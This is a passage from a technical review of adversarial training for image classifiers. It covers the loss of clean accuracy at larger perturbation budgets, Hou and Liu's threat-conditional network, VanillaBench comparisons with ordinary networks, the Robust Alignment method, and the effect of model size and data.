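Fragile features could explain a loss of clean accuracy at any budget, and the explanation becomes more plausible at larger budgets, which rule out more features. Tsipras and colleagues trained MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, with 97.4% clean accuracy. In the same paper, they wrote that training "would be impossible" against attacks large enough to change an image's true class, and gave 0.3 on MNIST and 0.125 (about 32/255) on CIFAR-10 as examples. So training can evidently succeed, by the usual measure, even when some perturbations change the label.

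Poor optimisation also matters more at large budgets, and there is direct evidence that part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Addepalli and colleagues raised the budget gradually to 16/255 instead of holding it there throughout, which gained 5.5 points of clean accuracy and lost only one point of robust accuracy. The data and the final budget were the same, so neither fragile features nor a shortage of images can explain the gain.

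### Clean accuracy at each training budget

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at each of five budgets and tested all of them at every budget with 20-step PGD. The last three rows show their Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which takes a budget as an extra input.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
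|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| TCN, input matched to the test budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
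| TCN, input fixed at 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| TCN, input fixed at 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

Among the PGD-trained and ordinary networks, the best one at each test budget is the one trained at that budget, except at 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 leads by 0.2 points. Moving from ordinary training to training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy at 1/255 by 29. Moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy more, by 4.4 points, and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 6.5.

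Clean accuracy falls by about 11 points in all, or 1.4 points per 1/255 of budget. The drop Addepalli and colleagues saw between 8/255 and 16/255 averaged 2 points per 1/255. The set-ups differ, but clean accuracy evidently keeps falling beyond the standard budget, whereas in the toy model it levels off once the weak features are useless.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, training at a budget of 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 from 75.4% to 55.6%. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found no loss at a budget of 0.1 and a loss of two points at 0.3.

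Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images does not avoid the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues got 79.6% clean and 41.9% robust accuracy by training only on perturbed images. When they left half of each batch clean, clean accuracy rose to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell to 37.6%, which is about the same effect as choosing a smaller budget.

### One network with an adjustable budget

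Hou and Liu designed the TCN to replace the separate networks with a single one. It turns the budget ε into a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies, and a small network converts these into two sets of numbers, Γ(ε) and B(ε). The main network's intermediate features F(x) then become

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

so that each channel of features gets its own scaling and shift for each budget. This adds 4.6% more parameters. During training, the program draws a budget at random for each attack, choosing zero more often than the others, and feeds the same budget to the network. In the trained ResNet-18, the scaling factors in every layer fell as the budget rose, but by less than four percentage points, so small adjustments seem to be enough to move between accuracy and robustness.

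With its input matched to each test, the TCN averages 74.7% accuracy over the five budgets, against 69.8% for the network trained at 8/255. But matching the input requires knowing in advance whether someone has attacked the image and how strongly, so nobody could obtain these results in normal use. With the input set to zero, the network has 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy at 8/255. With the input set to 8/255, it has 45.16% robust accuracy but 87.44% clean accuracy. The trade-off remains, but the user now chooses a point on it after training. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the method needs the budget as an input and leave unknown budgets to future work.

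Their mismatch tests address this by fixing the input and varying the attack. With its input fixed, the TCN had higher average accuracy than the PGD network trained at the same budget in every reported comparison. At 8/255, it was two to four points more accurate on clean images and at all four attack budgets. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on randomly chosen budgets, without the extra input, had similar clean accuracy (87.6%) but only 39.2% robust accuracy at 8/255.

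These advantages depend on evaluating with PGD. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the TCN's accuracy falls to 25.3%, below the 31.3% of the PGD-trained ResNet-18. With a WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.5% for the TCN and 37.5% for PGD training. Hou and Liu write that the TCN matches or beats the best PGD-trained network at every budget under all three attacks they used, but their own AutoAttack results contradict this. The 20-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that the TCN's gradients are partly misleading. The baseline is also weak, since *Robust Alignment* reports 46.7% against AutoAttack for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 at the same budget.

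The main tests also stop at 8/255. The "unseen" budgets of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255 all lie between budgets used in training. Another comparison lists budgets from 0 to 0.3 without giving a unit. These can't be ℓ∞ budgets on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, because an ordinary network kept 49.9% accuracy at 0.05, which would be about 13/255 on that scale, while the table above shows such a network failing almost completely at 4/255. It is therefore an open question whether one adjustable network could also cover 16/255.

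### The gap to ordinary networks of the same design

Papers on robustness usually compare robust networks with each other, which hides how much clean accuracy they all lose. *VanillaBench* compares 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. Its most useful comparison pairs robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. *VanillaBench* found only a related architecture for 94 of the 186, so the next table leaves those out.

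| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Average gap in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −20.5 to +0.4 |

Including the approximate matches widens the CIFAR-100 gap to 17.5 points and changes the others by half a point or less. Comparing with the best ordinary network of any design also widens the gap. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it becomes 12 points on average and about 6 for the ten most robust networks.

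Some of these figures probably understate the cost. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks used extra training data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. For some ImageNet architectures, the ordinary accuracy comes from an older training recipe even though a better one exists, so the one robust network that beats its ordinary counterpart may do so because of the older recipe. The accuracies also come from different papers and code libraries, and differences in training could shift individual gaps either way.

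All four budgets in *VanillaBench* are standard. The gap is smallest at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a fairly weak attack, which is consistent with the idea that the loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget. But this comparison is between two different norms, and *VanillaBench* includes no measurements above the standard budget in either.

### Spending less perturbation near the boundary

*Robust Alignment* is a recent attempt to narrow the gap. It starts from an experiment on CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual 8/255, can make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations for these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and small perturbations gave better clean accuracy than full ones. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images badly damaged robustness. At least some of the clean accuracy lost by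 training at 8/255 therefore brings no gain in robustness.

The resulting method gives these borderline images a small fixed perturbation and adds a second training goal. It makes two randomly altered versions of an image, x₁ and x₂, by ordinary data augmentation, attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′, and trains the network so that

f( λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ ) ≈ λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on one clean version and 0.7 on the other, an equal blend of the two attacked versions should get 0.8. The aim is for the network's internal features to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, without changing its final answer.

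Compared with PGD training, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The largest gain in clean accuracy was two points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The improvement in both measures is encouraging, but an ordinary ResNet-18 has 93% to 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the method recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy that robust training loses. It beats the best competing method in the same experiment by about a quarter of a point on each measure, which is no more than the variation between runs.

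*Robust Alignment* attributes the trade-off to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal features. The experiment on borderline images is consistent with this, but also with the simpler account of Balaji and colleagues, in which some images can't support a full-sized perturbation. The main experiments use a perturbation budget of 8/255. At a larger budget, the method would still train the network to keep its original answer, so it would not resolve the conflict over images whose true label the perturbation has changed.

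### What data and model size can buy

At standard budgets, larger networks and more data have substantially reduced the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, replacing the PGD-trained ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and accuracy against AutoAttack by 4.2. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench*, a much larger WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% against AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is close to that of an ordinary ResNet-18 but about six points below that of the best ordinary network. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. Network size, data and training methods all changed over that period, so these averages can't separate their effects.

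Larger networks also improve both clean and robust accuracy at large budgets. When Balaji and colleagues trained on ImageNet at a fixed 16/255, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 raised clean accuracy by 6.3 points and robust accuracy at that budget by 4.6 points, though they tested against a fairly weak attack. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues' WideResNet outperformed their ResNet-18 by five points in clean accuracy and by 4.5 points against AutoAttack at 16/255. These gains are about as large as those at the standard budget.

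*VanillaBench* covers only standard budgets, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling equations at 8/255, so the evidence on extra data does not extend to 16/255. More images should help at that budget where the network lacks examples, but they should help less where the attack has changed what the picture shows, because each new image brings its own wrongly labelled perturbations and the network may learn the wrong labels better. Training on steadily larger datasets at 16/255, and comparing clean accuracy with an ordinary network's each time, would show how much of the loss is due to limited data.
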